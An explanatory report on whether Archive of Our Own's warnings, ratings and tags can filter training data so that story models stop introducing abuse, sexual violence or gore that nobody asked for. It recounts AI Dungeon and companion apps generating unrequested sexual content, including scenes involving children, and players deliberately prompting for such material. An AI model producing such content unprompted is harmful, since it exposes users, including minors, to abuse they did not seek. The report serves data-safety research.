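# Community content warnings and tags as filters for training creative AI models

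## Story models and the themes they volunteer

A creative fine-tune is a general language model trained further on stories or role-play so that it can write fiction. Such models sometimes bring abuse, sexual violence or gore into a story when the user didn't ask for it and the genre doesn't require it. One possible remedy is to use the warnings and tags that writers attach to their own stories on Archive of Our Own (AO3), one of the largest fan-fiction archives. A developer could use these labels to leave some stories out of the training data, or train on all of the stories with the labels attached. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of AO3's labels for this purpose, so most of the evidence comes from studies of the labels themselves and from experiments on other kinds of text.

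The problem first drew wide attention with AI Dungeon, a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, built it in 2019 on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. For the December 2019 version, Walton took the largest GPT-2 and trained it further on about 30 megabytes of text from an online choose-your-own-adventure forum, according to deeplearning.ai's *Here Be Dragons*. The 50 Years of Text Games essay *2019* identifies the site as ChooseYourStory.com. The game had 100,000 players within a week and more than a million by February 2020, and Walton founded a company, Latitude, to run it.

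### What happened in AI Dungeon

Some players soon complained of sexual content they had not sought. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), the fullest account, reports that the game introduced sexual themes "unbidden", for example when players tried to travel by mounting a dragon. Walton acknowledged the problem on Reddit within days of the launch and said several players had sent in examples that disturbed them. In the early months players also pointed out that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. A reviewer for Utah Business tried the game in 2021, after it had moved to the much larger GPT-3. With the default "safe mode" switched off, the reviewer's first adventure, about a princess rescuing a kingdom, turned "extremely graphic". Walton told the reviewer that this was "not something we expected".

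Other players deliberately prompted the game for such content. In spring 2021, OpenAI's monitoring showed that some players were entering words that led the game to produce sexual stories about children, and OpenAI told Latitude to act. Latitude rushed out a filter so crude that the phrase "8-year-old laptop" could trigger it. At about the same time, a player exploited a security flaw to download several hundred thousand private adventures and, according to Wired, found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000. That figure includes words introduced by either the player or the model, so it doesn't measure how often the model introduced them. Latitude also failed to distinguish players' content from the model's, and admitted banning some players for content the model had written.

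It is harder to establish what the training data contained. Latitude confirms on AI Dungeon's help page *OpenAI and Filters* that community members found unsafe data in the fine-tuning set and that the company should have screened the set better. It removed the material and trained a new model, but the game continued to produce unsafe content, which Latitude attributes to unsafe data in OpenAI's base model. Latitude's account of the removal and retraining is stronger evidence than this explanation, because the account reflects badly on the company while the explanation shifts part of the blame to a former supplier. Latitude also gives no rates of unsafe content from before and after the clean-up. Writers on ChooseYourStory noticed that their characters' names appeared oddly often in the game, according to 50 Years of Text Games. This fits the idea that a small training set can strongly affect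 a model's output, but it does not show which stories, if any, led to a given graphic scene.

### Fine-tuning, and the labels on fan fiction

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next tokens in a huge body of text more probable, which means lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all the tokens xₜ. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of texts. AI Dungeon's fine-tuning set was 30 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the more than 40 gigabytes used to pretrain GPT-2. Walton formatted it as second-person narration broken up by player actions, which was enough to teach the model to answer an action with more narration. The model still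 retained most of what it had learned from the web. A graphic scene could therefore come from either pretraining or fine-tuning, which makes Latitude's explanation plausible. A developer who cleans only the fine-tuning set does not change what the model learned in pretraining.

AO3 is a non-profit, volunteer-run archive where fans post stories about existing characters and worlds. Every work must carry at least one of six archive warnings. Four name specific content: graphic violence, major character death, rape, and underage sex. A fifth states that no warning applies. The last, "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings", is an opt-out, so a work that carries it may contain any of the four. Authors can also add as many tags as they like, in any words and for any purpose, and volunteers link tags with the same meaning to one standard form, the canonical tag. These labels exist to help readers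 find or avoid stories, and whether they are good enough for choosing training data has to be measured.

In a hypothetical set of ten stories, four contain abuse and three have been labelled for abuse by their authors. Two of the labelled stories contain abuse, while the third has only a single line about a character's past that a strict reader would not count. Label recall is the share of stories with the theme that carry the label, here two out of four, or 50%. Label precision is the share of labelled stories that contain the theme, here two out of three, or 67%. If a developer removes the three labelled stories, two of the remaining seven contain abuse, so the residual contamination is 29%, down from 40%. The developer also loses one harmless story. For someone trying to keep a theme out, recall is usually the bigger worry, because poor recall leaves the theme in the data, whereas poor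 precision removes harmless stories.

### What counts as volunteered

A volunteered theme is a harmful theme that appears in a model's output although neither the prompt nor the genre calls for it. One such story proves little, so it is more useful to measure how often the theme appears. Let *v* be the share of stories that contain the theme when the prompts are neutral, and *r* the share when the prompts request it. A developer who allows dark fiction wants *v* to fall and *r* to stay roughly where it was. Training changes that lower *v* from 5% to 1% and *r* from 90% to 85% have worked, but if *r* falls to 10%, they have mostly removed the model's ability to write about the subject.

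This definition separates volunteering from several problems that people often discuss with it. Refusal, where a model declines a request, affects *r*. In jailbreaking, a user works around a model's restrictions to get content they want, so *v* does not apply. The definition applies whether or not the story approves of what it shows. A reader who asked for a gentle story about a lighthouse would have reason to complain about a torture scene, even if the story condemned the torture.

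Many requests fall somewhere between neutral and explicit. For these, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) scores the prompt and the response on the same severity scale, which shows when a response is more severe than its prompt. In one of its examples, a user mentions an interest in BDSM, which rates 2 for sexual content, and the model gpt-5.1 replies with detailed instructions that rate 3. The example is advice, not fiction, but a story model that turns a flirtation into a graphic scene would show the same pattern. A test can also wrongly attribute the user's material to the model. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found that harmful responses in harmless tasks, including story writing, mostly drew on what the user had supplied. A test that gives a model harmful material therefore mainly measures how much of it the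 model carries over, and provides little information about *v*.

Genre complicates the definition more than the prompt does. A murder in a crime story is not volunteered, because a reader who asks for a crime story expects one. A long scene of sexual violence against the victim may well be volunteered, since many crime stories have no such scene. Readers also expect death in a war story. A parent beating a child in a bedtime story is clearly volunteered, although traditional bedtime stories can be violent too, as when the wolf eats the grandmother in "Little Red Riding Hood". The tester therefore has to write down what the genre allows for each prompt before reading any output. The hardest prompt is "write a story" with no further detail, because fiction in general is full of death and conflict. For that prompt, comparing two models is probably more informative than looking at either model's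 rate alone. AO3's archive warnings solve only part of this problem, because they describe what a story contains, and a warning for graphic violence looks the same on a war story as on a domestic comedy that turns violent.

A model stripped of all dark themes would not serve a large part of the demand for AI fiction. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with free chatbots that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They found requests for fiction in 34% of the conversations. Of the fiction conversations, 49% involved fan fiction and 27% were sexually explicit, with some overlap. Heavy users dominate these figures, since 2% of the users who asked for fiction account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting one conversation per user lowers the share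 of fiction from 34% to 7.1%. The chatbots also required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test the limits. The exact proportions may therefore not hold elsewhere, although the conversations do show real demand for such fiction.

Users of companion products show the same demand. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai et al., 2026) examines 2,078 Reddit posts about Character.AI, a platform where users design chatbot characters for others to talk to. Some users objected to sexual turns they had not asked for, but far more complained that the platform's filters were too restrictive. A developer who strips out dark themes would please the first group at the expense of the second, even though the first group objected only to content they had not requested.

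### How to measure it

A simple test for volunteered themes starts with a fixed set of neutral prompts. The tester draws many stories from the model for each one, and a judge, human or automatic, marks every story against a written standard. Two recent studies of other questions show how to design the prompts and collect the stories. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) measured gender stereotypes in bedtime stories from 16 models. It used a single template for a story of 100 to 200 words with one main character and a clear moral, and varied only the narrator's role, the country and the cue to the child's gender, which makes differences in the output easier to attribute. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sent five near-identical prompts, such as "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each to each of four models. The 20,000 stories cost 180 dollars. A test of volunteered themes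 could combine the two designs, with a few dozen prompts from different genres and at least a hundred stories for each.

The number of stories matters because the rates in question are low. Suppose the judge finds no abuse in 300 stories. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), which is just under 1%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, then, 300 clean stories are still consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 100. (Dividing three by the number of stories gives approximately the same limit, so it takes 3,000 clean stories to bring it down to 0.1%.) For a service that writes 10,000 bedtime stories a day, a rate of 1% means 100 stories containing abuse every day. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on an earlier language model, similarly judges that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred is likely to be a serious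 problem for an application.

Comparing two models takes even more data. To have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 stories from each model. This matters for AO3's labels because the obvious experiment compares a model trained on everything with one trained only on the stories left after filtering by label. At the prices Hamilton and Mimno paid, cost does not justify a smaller sample. The calculation assumes that the stories are independent draws from one population of prompts. Three hundred stories from a single prompt set a limit on the rate only for that prompt.

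The automatic judge also makes errors. Gupta and colleagues tested theirs, an OpenAI model with written instructions, against 300 conversations that all three authors had labelled by hand. The authors' labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 for fiction and 0.80 for explicit content, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The judge did well on fiction, but for explicit content its precision was 0.84 and its recall only 0.69. If a judge of stories missed as many cases, finding none in 300 stories would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.4%, instead of 1%. False alarms matter more when a theme is rarer. If 1% of stories contain abuse and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the others, about half of the flagged stories contain no abuse, even if the judge never misses a case. People therefore have to read the flagged stories and a sample of those the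 judge passed.

### What the published measurements show

The precedent for this kind of test is older than most of the products. For *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues gave five language models, including GPT-3, only the marker that opens a text and collected 10,000 short passages from each. An automatic classifier, the Perspective API, scored every passage for toxicity, defined as rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. A score above 0.5 counted as toxic. The expected highest score passed 0.5 within 100 passages for all five models, and 0.9 within 1,000 for most.

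Gehman and colleagues then took 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had each model continue every opening 25 times. At least one continuation was toxic for 82% to 90% of toxic openings and 44% to 60% of non-toxic ones, depending on the model. These figures are high partly because each allows 25 attempts. GPT-2 with no opening produced at least one toxic passage in 33% of batches of 25, or about 1.6% per passage. For non-toxic openings its figure was 48%, or an average of at least 2.6% per continuation. Both per-passage rates are above the 1% that 300 clean samples could rule out. The split between toxic and non-toxic openings is the same as the one between *r* and *v*, although a toxic opening is not quite a request.

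GPT-1, which OpenAI pretrained on books, produced more toxic language without a prompt than the models trained mainly on web pages. Gehman and colleagues cite the high toxicity of the book corpus as a likely reason. Another model, CTRL, produced clearly less toxic language when set to write in the style of Wikipedia. With openings from the web, however, it was nearly as toxic as the rest, so a model's toxicity without a prompt was a poor guide to its toxicity with one. These models are now very old, and the passages were at most 20 tokens long, too short for a plot. The classifier also responds to wording, so it would probably score a calm, polite account of a father locking a child in a cellar as safe.

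A much more recent study, which comes close to the right set-up, has the same weakness. In *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs*, Shen, Gilda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on children's stories written by larger models, then generated 1,290 new stories per model in each of four experiments. Average toxicity was close to zero, but a few stories scored far higher than the rest. The average is the wrong measure here because it hides rare high scores. If one story in a hundred scores 0.9 and the others score zero, the average is only 0.009. Still, the result is some evidence that a model fine-tuned on tame stories, and asked for tame stories, seldom produces offensive language. It doesn't show what happens when the training stories come from an archive that also contains rape and torture.

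Published figures for companion chatbots are higher and harder to interpret. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) put about 100 companionship queries to each of five general models and judged between 10% and 16% of the conversations inappropriate. The prompts were not neutral, because a query about companionship already invites closeness. The samples are also small. The 95% interval is about 9% to 25% for 16 cases in 100 and about 5% to 18% for 10 in 100, so the ranking of the five models may be due to chance.

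User complaints are closer to what AI Dungeon's players experienced, but they don't provide a rate. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, searched 35,105 negative reviews of the companion app Replika for reports of unwanted sexual behaviour. They first wrote a definition, and two annotators who applied it to 500 reviews agreed almost perfectly. An automatic classifier then flagged 1,040 reviews, and the annotators rejected 240 of them (23%) as false alarms. The remaining 800 show that the problem affected many people, including some who had told the app to stop. A rate can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how many conversations the reviews came from or how many affected users didn't complain.

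On Character.AI, the person who creates a character writes a greeting and can add a description, and the platform passes these to the model along with whatever the user types. Kieserman and colleagues found that many such descriptions of romantic characters include violence or unequal power, so a scene that seems unprompted to the user may follow from what the creator wrote. Some complaints do sound as if the model introduced the theme without prompting, such as those about flirtation during a family role-play between parents and children. One user guessed that the developers had trained the bots on fan fiction about dubious consent. The guess is reasonable, but Kieserman and colleagues report it only as speculation.

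Filtering training stories by tag assumes that a model's stories will reflect the ones it was trained on. Hamilton and Mimno's results suggest that this may not hold. The four models they tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, wrote very tame stories, 88.3% of which contained at least one of 11 stock words, including "Elias", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse". The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its model, OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. Fewer than 4% of the 78,958 stories used to train the model after pretraining contained any of the stock words. Several clusters in the same data often featured adult content and crude humour, but Hamilton and Mimno report that OLMo 3 does not typically write such material, though they did not measure a rate.

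They suggest, but leave for others to test, that the later stages of training, in which developers reward the model for preferred answers, favour the safest stories. The stock words appeared in 8.0% and 10.9% of stories from those stages, against 3.0% in the ordinary fine-tuning data. A developer who fine-tunes on fan fiction and stops there skips those stages, so the result for OLMo 3 may not apply. Either way, the share of abusive stories in a training set predicts *v* poorly. To find out how useful AO3's labels are, a developer would have to train one model on the full set and another on the labelled selection, then count the themes in each model's stories.

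## What a mandatory archive warning tells you

Before running that experiment, a developer has to decide which stories count as labelled for a theme and which count as free of it. AO3's rules settle part of this. The fullest explanation is *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025), a news post from the volunteer committee that enforces the site's terms of service. The committee explains that warnings and ratings both mean "may contain", not "must contain", and that an author can always decline to give a specific one. A warning therefore doesn't prove that a story contains the theme, and a missing warning can mean several different things.

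### The six warnings and the five ratings

AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* defines the six archive warnings roughly as follows:

- Graphic Depictions of Violence: the work may contain gore or graphic violence in detail.
- Major Character Death: a prominent character may die.
- Rape/Non-Con: someone in the story may be subjected to sex without consenting.
- Underage Sex: characters younger than 18 may be involved in sexual activity that the story shows or describes.
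- Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings (the opt-out label): the work may contain any of these four things, or none of them.
- No Archive Warnings Apply: if the work carries no other warning, it contains nothing detailed on the four subjects, though it may mention them briefly.

A warning covers the whole work as currently posted and does not show where the content is or how much of it there is. A 200,000-word novel with one gory page carries the same warning as a short story that is gory throughout. A developer who removes both works loses far more harmless text from the novel.

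Every work also has one of five ratings. General Audiences means suitable for all ages, and Teen and Up means possibly unsuitable for children under 13. Mature works may contain adult themes, and Explicit works may contain them in more graphic form. Not Rated, the default, can cover any content. AO3 enforces only one boundary, which is that a work with graphic sex, violence or other adult content can't be rated General or Teen. Authors choose freely between General and Teen, and between Mature and Explicit, and AO3 never makes them lower a rating. A developer who treats the ratings as a five-step measure of intensity is therefore relying mostly on authors' judgment.

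Ratings also don't distinguish one kind of content from another. An Explicit story may contain a long torture scene or a detailed sex scene between willing adults, and a story rated Teen can carry the warning for Major Character Death. Ratings and warnings are sometimes more informative together. If a work has the opt-out label and a Teen rating, its hero may die, but the rating rule excludes graphic violence. This inference holds only if the author understood the rule, and AO3 tells readers to treat opt-out works as a risk whatever other tags they carry.

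The list of warnings is short because volunteers have to enforce it. In the announcement that settled the present set of six, AO3 (2009) explained that its abuse team could not be responsible for the accuracy of an unlimited number of tags. The extra warning users requested most was probably for dubious consent, where it is unclear whether a character agrees to sex. AO3 left it out because volunteers would have had to rule on cases that are ambiguous by definition. AO3 also cautioned that No Archive Warnings Apply does not mean a story is "safe". Suicide, self-harm, incest between adults and emotional abuse need no archive warning unless the story also contains one of the four listed subjects. Authors can mention them in additional tags, but nobody checks those for accuracy.

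### A required label without required disclosure

AO3's *Content Policy* lets the site make the warning field mandatory, but the opt-out label always satisfies the requirement. An author whose story contains a rape scene can tick either Rape/Non-Con or the opt-out label, and breaks the rule only by ticking neither. A mandatory warning field therefore requires authors to choose a label, but not to reveal what is in the story.

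If every author followed the rules, every work with a detailed rape scene would carry either the specific warning or the opt-out label, so the two labels together would have 100% recall. The recall of the specific warning alone could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of these authors opted out.

AO3's rules do not protect label precision. An author may warn for Major Character Death in a story where nobody dies, or rate a gentle domestic story Explicit, and AO3 will not remove a surplus warning. Some surplus warnings are probably honest, since a writer may warn for a death planned for a later chapter of a serial and then never write that chapter.

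Authors can also opt out of only some warnings. If a story contains a rape and the death of a main character, the author may warn for the rape and add the opt-out label to keep the death a surprise. AO3 once had a separate label for this, "Choose Not To Warn for Some Content", but merged it into the general opt-out in December 2009 because users found it confusing.

The six labels allow 63 combinations, which fall into seven groups:

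| Labels on the work | Themes with a specific warning | The rest of the four themes |
|---|---|---|
| One or more specific warnings | Theme possible | Theme should be absent |
| Specific warnings + No Archive Warnings Apply | Theme possible | Theme should be absent |
| Specific warnings + opt-out | Theme possible | Unknown |
| Specific warnings + opt-out + No Archive Warnings Apply | Theme possible | Unknown |
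| Opt-out only | (none) | Unknown |
| Opt-out + No Archive Warnings Apply | (none) | Unknown |
| No Archive Warnings Apply only | (none) | Theme should be absent |

The table can be reduced to two checks for any single theme. If the work carries the warning for that theme, the theme is possible. If it doesn't, the opt-out label means the theme's presence is unknown, and without that label the theme should be absent. No Archive Warnings Apply never changes the result, because any other warning overrides it. Some authors add it alongside Major Character Death to stress that the other three warnings don't apply. Others add it alongside the opt-out label when they think a scene is open to interpretation.

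A developer who keeps every work marked No Archive Warnings Apply will therefore also keep some that carry a specific warning. The fan statistician destinationtoast, in *[Fandom stats] Warnings on AO3* (2013), found hundreds and possibly thousands of works that combined No Archive Warnings Apply with at least one specific warning, and thousands that combined a specific warning with the opt-out label. Two works carried all six labels.

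### What needs no warning

Even where the table gives "theme should be absent", the theme is absent only by AO3's definition, which is narrower than many readers would expect. A developer may therefore wrongly assume that a set of stories with no warnings is free of these themes, and train on it.

The committee requires the warnings for rape and graphic violence only when the work shows the event "onscreen", meaning that the scene takes place in the text. A story about the months after a rape needs no warning if it leaves out the attack, and neither does one in which a prisoner hears torture through a wall. For violence, the scene must also be graphic. A scene that describes a father beating his child in a few plain sentences, with no blood or injury, probably doesn't require the warning. A filter that relies on the warning could therefore miss it, though a parent would not want a model to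 add such a scene unprompted to a bedtime story.

Brief references are also exempt, and the author decides what counts as brief. AO3 says it generally won't overrule an author when the content is a reference or "otherwise not portrayed in explicit detail". This makes it somewhat unclear whether a scene that happens on the page but isn't explicit needs a warning. Elsewhere in the FAQ, AO3 describes a warning as a sign of possible on-screen content at any level of detail, which seems to include such scenes, but in practice the author's choice will usually stand.

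Single references to trauma may do little harm in training, because a model learns much less from a sentence about a character's past than from a full scene. But a model trained on many stories built around trauma that happened off the page could learn to routinely give its characters histories of abuse, even if it never learned to write the abuse itself. No study appears to have tested this.

Dubious consent is probably the widest gap. The committee lets authors decide whether to use the rape warning for plots in which a drug or a spell makes characters want sex, or in which they must have sex to survive. But the official FAQ describes the warning as being for characters who are clearly unwilling "or otherwise forced", and someone who will die without having sex is arguably forced. Two careful authors could therefore label the same story differently. A developer who removes only the works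 with a rape warning would leave much of this fiction in.

Whether a story needs the character death warning depends mainly on how it ends. If a character dies in chapter three and comes back in chapter nine, the story needs no warning, provided chapter nine is already posted. A time-loop story could therefore show the same person dying ten times without a warning. If the character comes back only in a sequel, the first work needs the warning. The author decides whether an ambiguous death counts, and a vampire or robot that can still think and act generally doesn't count as dead. The deaths of minor characters don't require a warning, however many there are.

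AO3 also requires the death warning if a character dies before the story begins and grief for that character is a major part of it. A quiet story about a funeral then carries the same label as one that ends with the hero's execution. If a developer used the label to keep death scenes out of a model for small children, the filter would remove some stories without death scenes and miss some that have them.

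### Sexual content involving minors

The Underage Sex warning needs separate treatment because a developer can't accept even a small number of missed works. AO3 intends it for depictions of sexual activity involving characters under 18, whatever the age of consent where the author lives or in the world of the story. The gaps already described apply here too, since the author can opt out and off-screen content needs no warning.

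The committee also assumes that a character is an adult unless something in the work indicates otherwise, such as a stated age or a setting in a particular school year. This applies even if the character is a minor in the original book or series. A work can therefore comply with every rule, carry no warning, and still involve a character whom most readers know as a child. A language model has very likely learned the ages of well-known characters from its pretraining data, so it may still represent the character as a minor even when the work gives no indication of age. AO3 doesn't require the rape warning on grounds of age alone, so that warning won't reliably identify these works either.

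AO3 bans sexual photographs and photorealistic images from works with underage sexual content, and it counts any indication of age in the tags, notes or text, not just the warning. The site operates under New York law and leaves it to users to know and follow the law where they live. A developer can use the warning as one safeguard but also needs legal advice and a check of the text itself, and should probably exclude all sexual content unless the work makes clear that everyone involved is an adult.

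In November 2024, AO3 renamed its "Underage" warning "Underage Sex". It relabelled all existing works automatically and said that neither the meaning of the warning nor its enforcement would change (AO3, 2024). Authors who had chosen the one-word label now had a more specific one on their work. Data collected before 19 November 2024 contain the old name and later data contain the new one, so a filter that looks for only one name will miss every work labelled with the other.

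The renaming may also have changed which works carry the warning. AO3 told authors who disliked the new wording that they could switch to the opt-out label at any time, and each switch moved a known case into the unknown group. Some authors may have used the old label for nonsexual stories about teenagers, which the new name probably discourages. There is some older evidence that authors considered more than the age limit. In *[Fandom stats] Warnings, triggers, and squick* (2015), destinationtoast compared nine character pairings across three fandoms and found that authors generally used the warning more often when one character was an adult and the other was not. The same pattern could appear if authors set more stories about same-age pairs in the characters' adult years. Nobody seems to have compared the label's use before and after the renaming.

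### How AO3 enforces the rules

AO3 finds out about a missing warning when a reader reports it. Under AO3's *Terms of Service*, nobody screens works or their tags before they appear on the site. AO3 also asks readers not to go looking for mislabelled works, because duplicate reports slow down the committee that handles them.

A volunteer has to confirm each reported problem in the text. If a report says only that an 80,000-word story "contains rape", the volunteer may not find the scene. The committee then asks for more information and closes the report if it gets none. Processing a report can take several months. Errors therefore probably last longest in long works, where the scene is hard to find, and in works with few readers, whose readers may never report them. A data set also keeps the labels that works had on the day it was collected, including any that AO3 later corrected.

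When the committee confirms that a required warning is missing, it emails the author, who can add either the specific warning or the opt-out label. If the author does nothing, the committee adds the opt-out label, even though a volunteer has read the scene and knows which specific warning applies. This is enough for readers who avoid opt-out works, but developers can't learn from the label which warning the volunteer found to apply. AO3 doesn't delete works for missing warnings, and it seldom penalises authors unless they undo a correction, keep mislabelling after the committee has contacted them, or mislabel works to harass someone.

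Reports of insufficient ratings or warnings are rare relative to the size of the archive. The Organization for Transformative Works (OTW), the non-profit that runs AO3, reported that the committee received about 47,500 complaints and questions in 2025 (OTW, 2026). Of these, 2%, or roughly 950, concerned insufficient ratings or warnings. AO3's front page listed 17.88 million works in early July 2026, which makes about one such report for every 19,000 works. The true number of mislabelled works could be far higher, because readers who notice a missing warning may close the story without reporting it, and the committee acknowledges that wrong ratings and warnings "are a problem on AO3". However, the 950 reports include duplicates and reports that the committee rejected.

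The committee has plenty of other work. In 2025, 36% of complaints were that a post was not a fan work, and another 26% were about spam comments. Total complaints had risen about 70% from the 27,700 that AO3 (2025) reported for 2024. With that workload, the committee is unlikely to start checking labels on its own initiative.

### How many works carry each label

The only full official breakdown of the labels appears to be the one AO3 published in October 2012, when the archive held 459,655 works (AO3, 2012). Almost two in three works carried No Archive Warnings Apply, and about a quarter carried the opt-out label. The specific warnings were much rarer. Major Character Death was on 3.9% of works, Graphic Depictions of Violence on 3.7%, Underage on 2.2% and Rape/Non-Con on 1.9%. Teen and Up was the most common rating, at 31%, followed by General Audiences at just under 30%, Explicit at 18%,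 Mature at 16% and Not Rated at 5%.

Later counts are partial. In May 2013, destinationtoast found at least one of the four specific warnings on 9.4% of works. By 2015, the warnings for violence and character death were each on close to 5% of works, and the other two were each on about half as many. The most recent figure covers only violence. For *Trigger Warnings* (2022), Wolska, Schröder and colleagues collected every publicly accessible work they could retrieve and found the violence warning on 571,525 of 7,866,512, or 7.3%.

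The share of works with a violence warning therefore roughly doubled in ten years. Stories may have become more violent, authors may have become more willing to warn, or new fandoms with violent source material may have grown. The collection by Wolska and colleagues also left out works that only logged-in users can see, so the counts don't cover quite the same population. The archive has more than doubled in size since then, and none of these percentages should replace a count on the actual training set.

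None of them gives the share of works that contain violence, either. Wolska and colleagues note that the true share is unknown because authors can opt out. The 2012 labels can only narrow it to between 3.7%, if no opt-out work was graphically violent, and almost 29%, if all of them were. This range assumes that every violence warning was accurate, that every author who didn't opt out labelled correctly, and that no work carried both the violence warning and the opt-out label.

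### Who opts out

We could narrow it by assuming that opt-out works resemble the rest. Then 4.9% of them would contain graphic violence, the same share as in the works whose authors didn't opt out, and the share for the whole archive would also be 4.9%. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when an assumption of this kind holds. It probably doesn't hold for AO3, because whether an author opts out depends partly on what is in the story.

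AO3 suggests the opt-out label to authors who want to avoid giving away a twist, such as a death in the story. It also offers the label to authors who aren't sure whether their content needs a warning, and they usually have something borderline in the text. The committee adds the label to works in which it has confirmed a missing warning. These three uses make the four themes more common among opt-out works. The effect probably differs between themes, and avoiding spoilers probably matters most for Major Character Death.

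A made-up example shows how large the difference can be. Of 1,000 stories, 100 contain a given theme. Writers opt out for half of those 100 and for 200 of the other 900. The opt-out group then has 250 stories, a quarter of the total, as on AO3 in 2012. The theme appears in 50 of them (20%) and in 50 of the remaining 750 (6.7%). It is three times as common in the opt-out group, although four out of five stories there don't contain it. Keeping or dropping opt-out works therefore affects the content of the training set as well as its size.

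Some authors opt out for reasons unrelated to the story, which weakens the link between the opt-out label and the story's content. Szabo Dorottya, writing for the OTW's research blog Fanhackers (2026), describes users as "trying to guess" which warning applies to their stories and mentions always using the opt-out label. An author who always opts out gives a comedy and a murder story the same label.

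In 2013, readers told destinationtoast that the posting form ticked the opt-out box by default, so some authors may have left it ticked without thinking. The form now has no default, and authors have to choose. An opt-out label on an old story is therefore probably weaker evidence of dark content than the same label on a recent one. To estimate how often opt-out works contain a theme, a developer would do better to read a sample from each period than to assume one rate for the whole archive.

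## Free tags and how volunteers organise them

Additional tags can fill many of the gaps that the archive warnings leave. But authors word the same theme in many ways, and mix tags about content with unrelated tags. A developer who wants to filter by additional tags has to group them first, and AO3's volunteers have already done much of that work.

### Between free tagging and a fixed list

A folksonomy is a set of labels that users invent for themselves, like hashtags. Bullard (2017), in *Classification Design*, describes its usual weaknesses. Misspellings and variants split one idea across several labels, and a label like "orange" can mean either the colour or the fruit. People also write labels that are useful only to themselves, such as "to read". Most labels are used very few times, and the popular ones are often too general to help.

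A controlled vocabulary avoids these problems by offering a fixed list. FanFiction.net, another large archive, has authors pick genres and characters from menus. But somebody has to keep such a list up to date, and authors can't label a theme that isn't on it. AO3's six archive warnings are a small controlled vocabulary with the same limitation.

For its other tags, AO3 considered using a fixed list, approving every new tag, or leaving the tags unorganised. The first two would have needed an enormous number of volunteers, and the third would have made readers search for every variant of a name (AO3, 2012). AO3 decided to display whatever authors write and have volunteers, called tag wranglers, link the tags behind the scenes. Bullard, who studied the volunteers at a fan archive she gave a pseudonym, calls this kind of system a curated folksonomy, and Price (2019) applies the term to AO3 in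 *Fandom, Folksonomies and Creativity*.

Some sites with curated folksonomies, such as the programming site Stack Overflow, automatically replace a user's tag with the preferred synonym. AO3 leaves the author's words on the work, so a developer can collect both the original wording and the volunteers' interpretation of it.

### How wranglers link tags about abuse

Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023), in *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, illustrate the system with tags about abuse. Suppose that four authors write "Warning: Abuse", "#abuse (like a LOT of abuse)", "Warning: Sexual abuse" and "Abusive John". The last refers to John Winchester, the heroes' father in the television series *Supernatural*. Wranglers can make three kinds of link, which AO3's *Wrangling Guidelines* define:

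- **Synonym to canonical tag.** The first two tags become synonyms of "Abuse", the third of "Sexual Abuse", and the fourth of "Abusive John Winchester".
- **Narrower to broader tag.** "Sexual Abuse" goes under "Abuse". AO3 calls the narrower one a subtag and the broader one a metatag.
- **Tag to fandom.** "Abusive John Winchester" belongs to *Supernatural*. "Abuse" could occur in any fandom, so it goes into a general group called "No Fandom".

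A search for a tag on AO3 also covers any narrower tags linked to it, but not broader ones. A search for "Abuse" finds works tagged "Sexual Abuse", but a search for "Sexual Abuse" doesn't find works tagged only "Abuse", even if the abuse in them is sexual. A developer who excludes only works tagged "Sexual Abuse" will therefore keep those works. AO3 lets wranglers decide whether to place tags about particular characters under a general tag, so a search for "Abuse" may miss works tagged "Abusive John Winchester".

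AO3 tells wranglers to treat tags as synonyms only if they mean exactly the same thing. A new canonical tag normally requires three users to have tagged the idea on three different works, and busy fandoms may set a higher threshold. Wranglers leave most single-use tags unlinked, along with any tag that combines two ideas, such as a warning for graphic sex and explicit language. A developer who relied on canonical tags alone would therefore miss a clear warning such as "cw: rape and torture", because it would not be linked to either theme.

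Wranglers standardise the wording of tags and do not check whether a story fits them. A wrangler who links "Warning: Abuse" to "Abuse" is judging only that the two phrases mean the same thing. Some wranglers do look at stories to make sense of a strange tag, as one volunteer mentions in AO3's *International Volunteer Day* (2026), but they can't change the author's choice. Even when the wrangling is done well, a gentle comedy wrongly tagged "Abuse" will end up in the abuse group, and a story about abuse that lacks the tag will be left out.

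Other sites do let users correct tags. Nelson and Watson's *Know the Difference* compares AO3 with E-Hentai, a site for erotic comics whose users vote on tags and can remove ones that don't fit. The paper describes this system but doesn't measure how accurate the resulting tags are. AO3's nearest equivalent is the bookmark, to which readers can add their own tags. These might reveal themes that an author didn't tag, though nobody seems to have tested this.

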